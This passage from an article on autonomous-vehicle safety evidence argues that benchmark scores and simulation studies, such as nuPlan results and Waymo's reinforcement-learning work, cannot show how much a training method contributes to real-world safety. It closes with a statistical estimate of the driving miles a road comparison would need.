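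| Traffic law | Compliance with the rules of the road | Only what the benchmark scores, and nuPlan's score ignores red lights |
| Simulator | Its scope and limitations | Its name and settings, rarely a comparison with real driving |
| Technical failures | A safe response when something breaks | Usually nothing |
| After release | Continued monitoring and reporting | Nothing, because there is no release |

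The purpose of most of these papers is to compare training methods, which doesn't require a safety case. But even an excellent benchmark score would provide only a small part of the evidence a safety case needs.

A good road record also can't be credited to a training method. Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, its planner, its choice of streets, the people who maintain the cars, and the remote staff who give a car extra information when it meets something unusual. Waymo's researchers have shown in simulation that adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduces failures in difficult scenes, but their study doesn't show how much either method contributes to the taxis' record.

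To measure on the road how much a training method contributes to safety, Waymo would have to run two versions of its service that differed only in how it had trained the planner. Suppose one version had injury crashes at Waymo's present rate and the other had 20% fewer per mile. Each version would have to drive about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly twice as far as all of Waymo's driverless cars combined had driven by June 2026.
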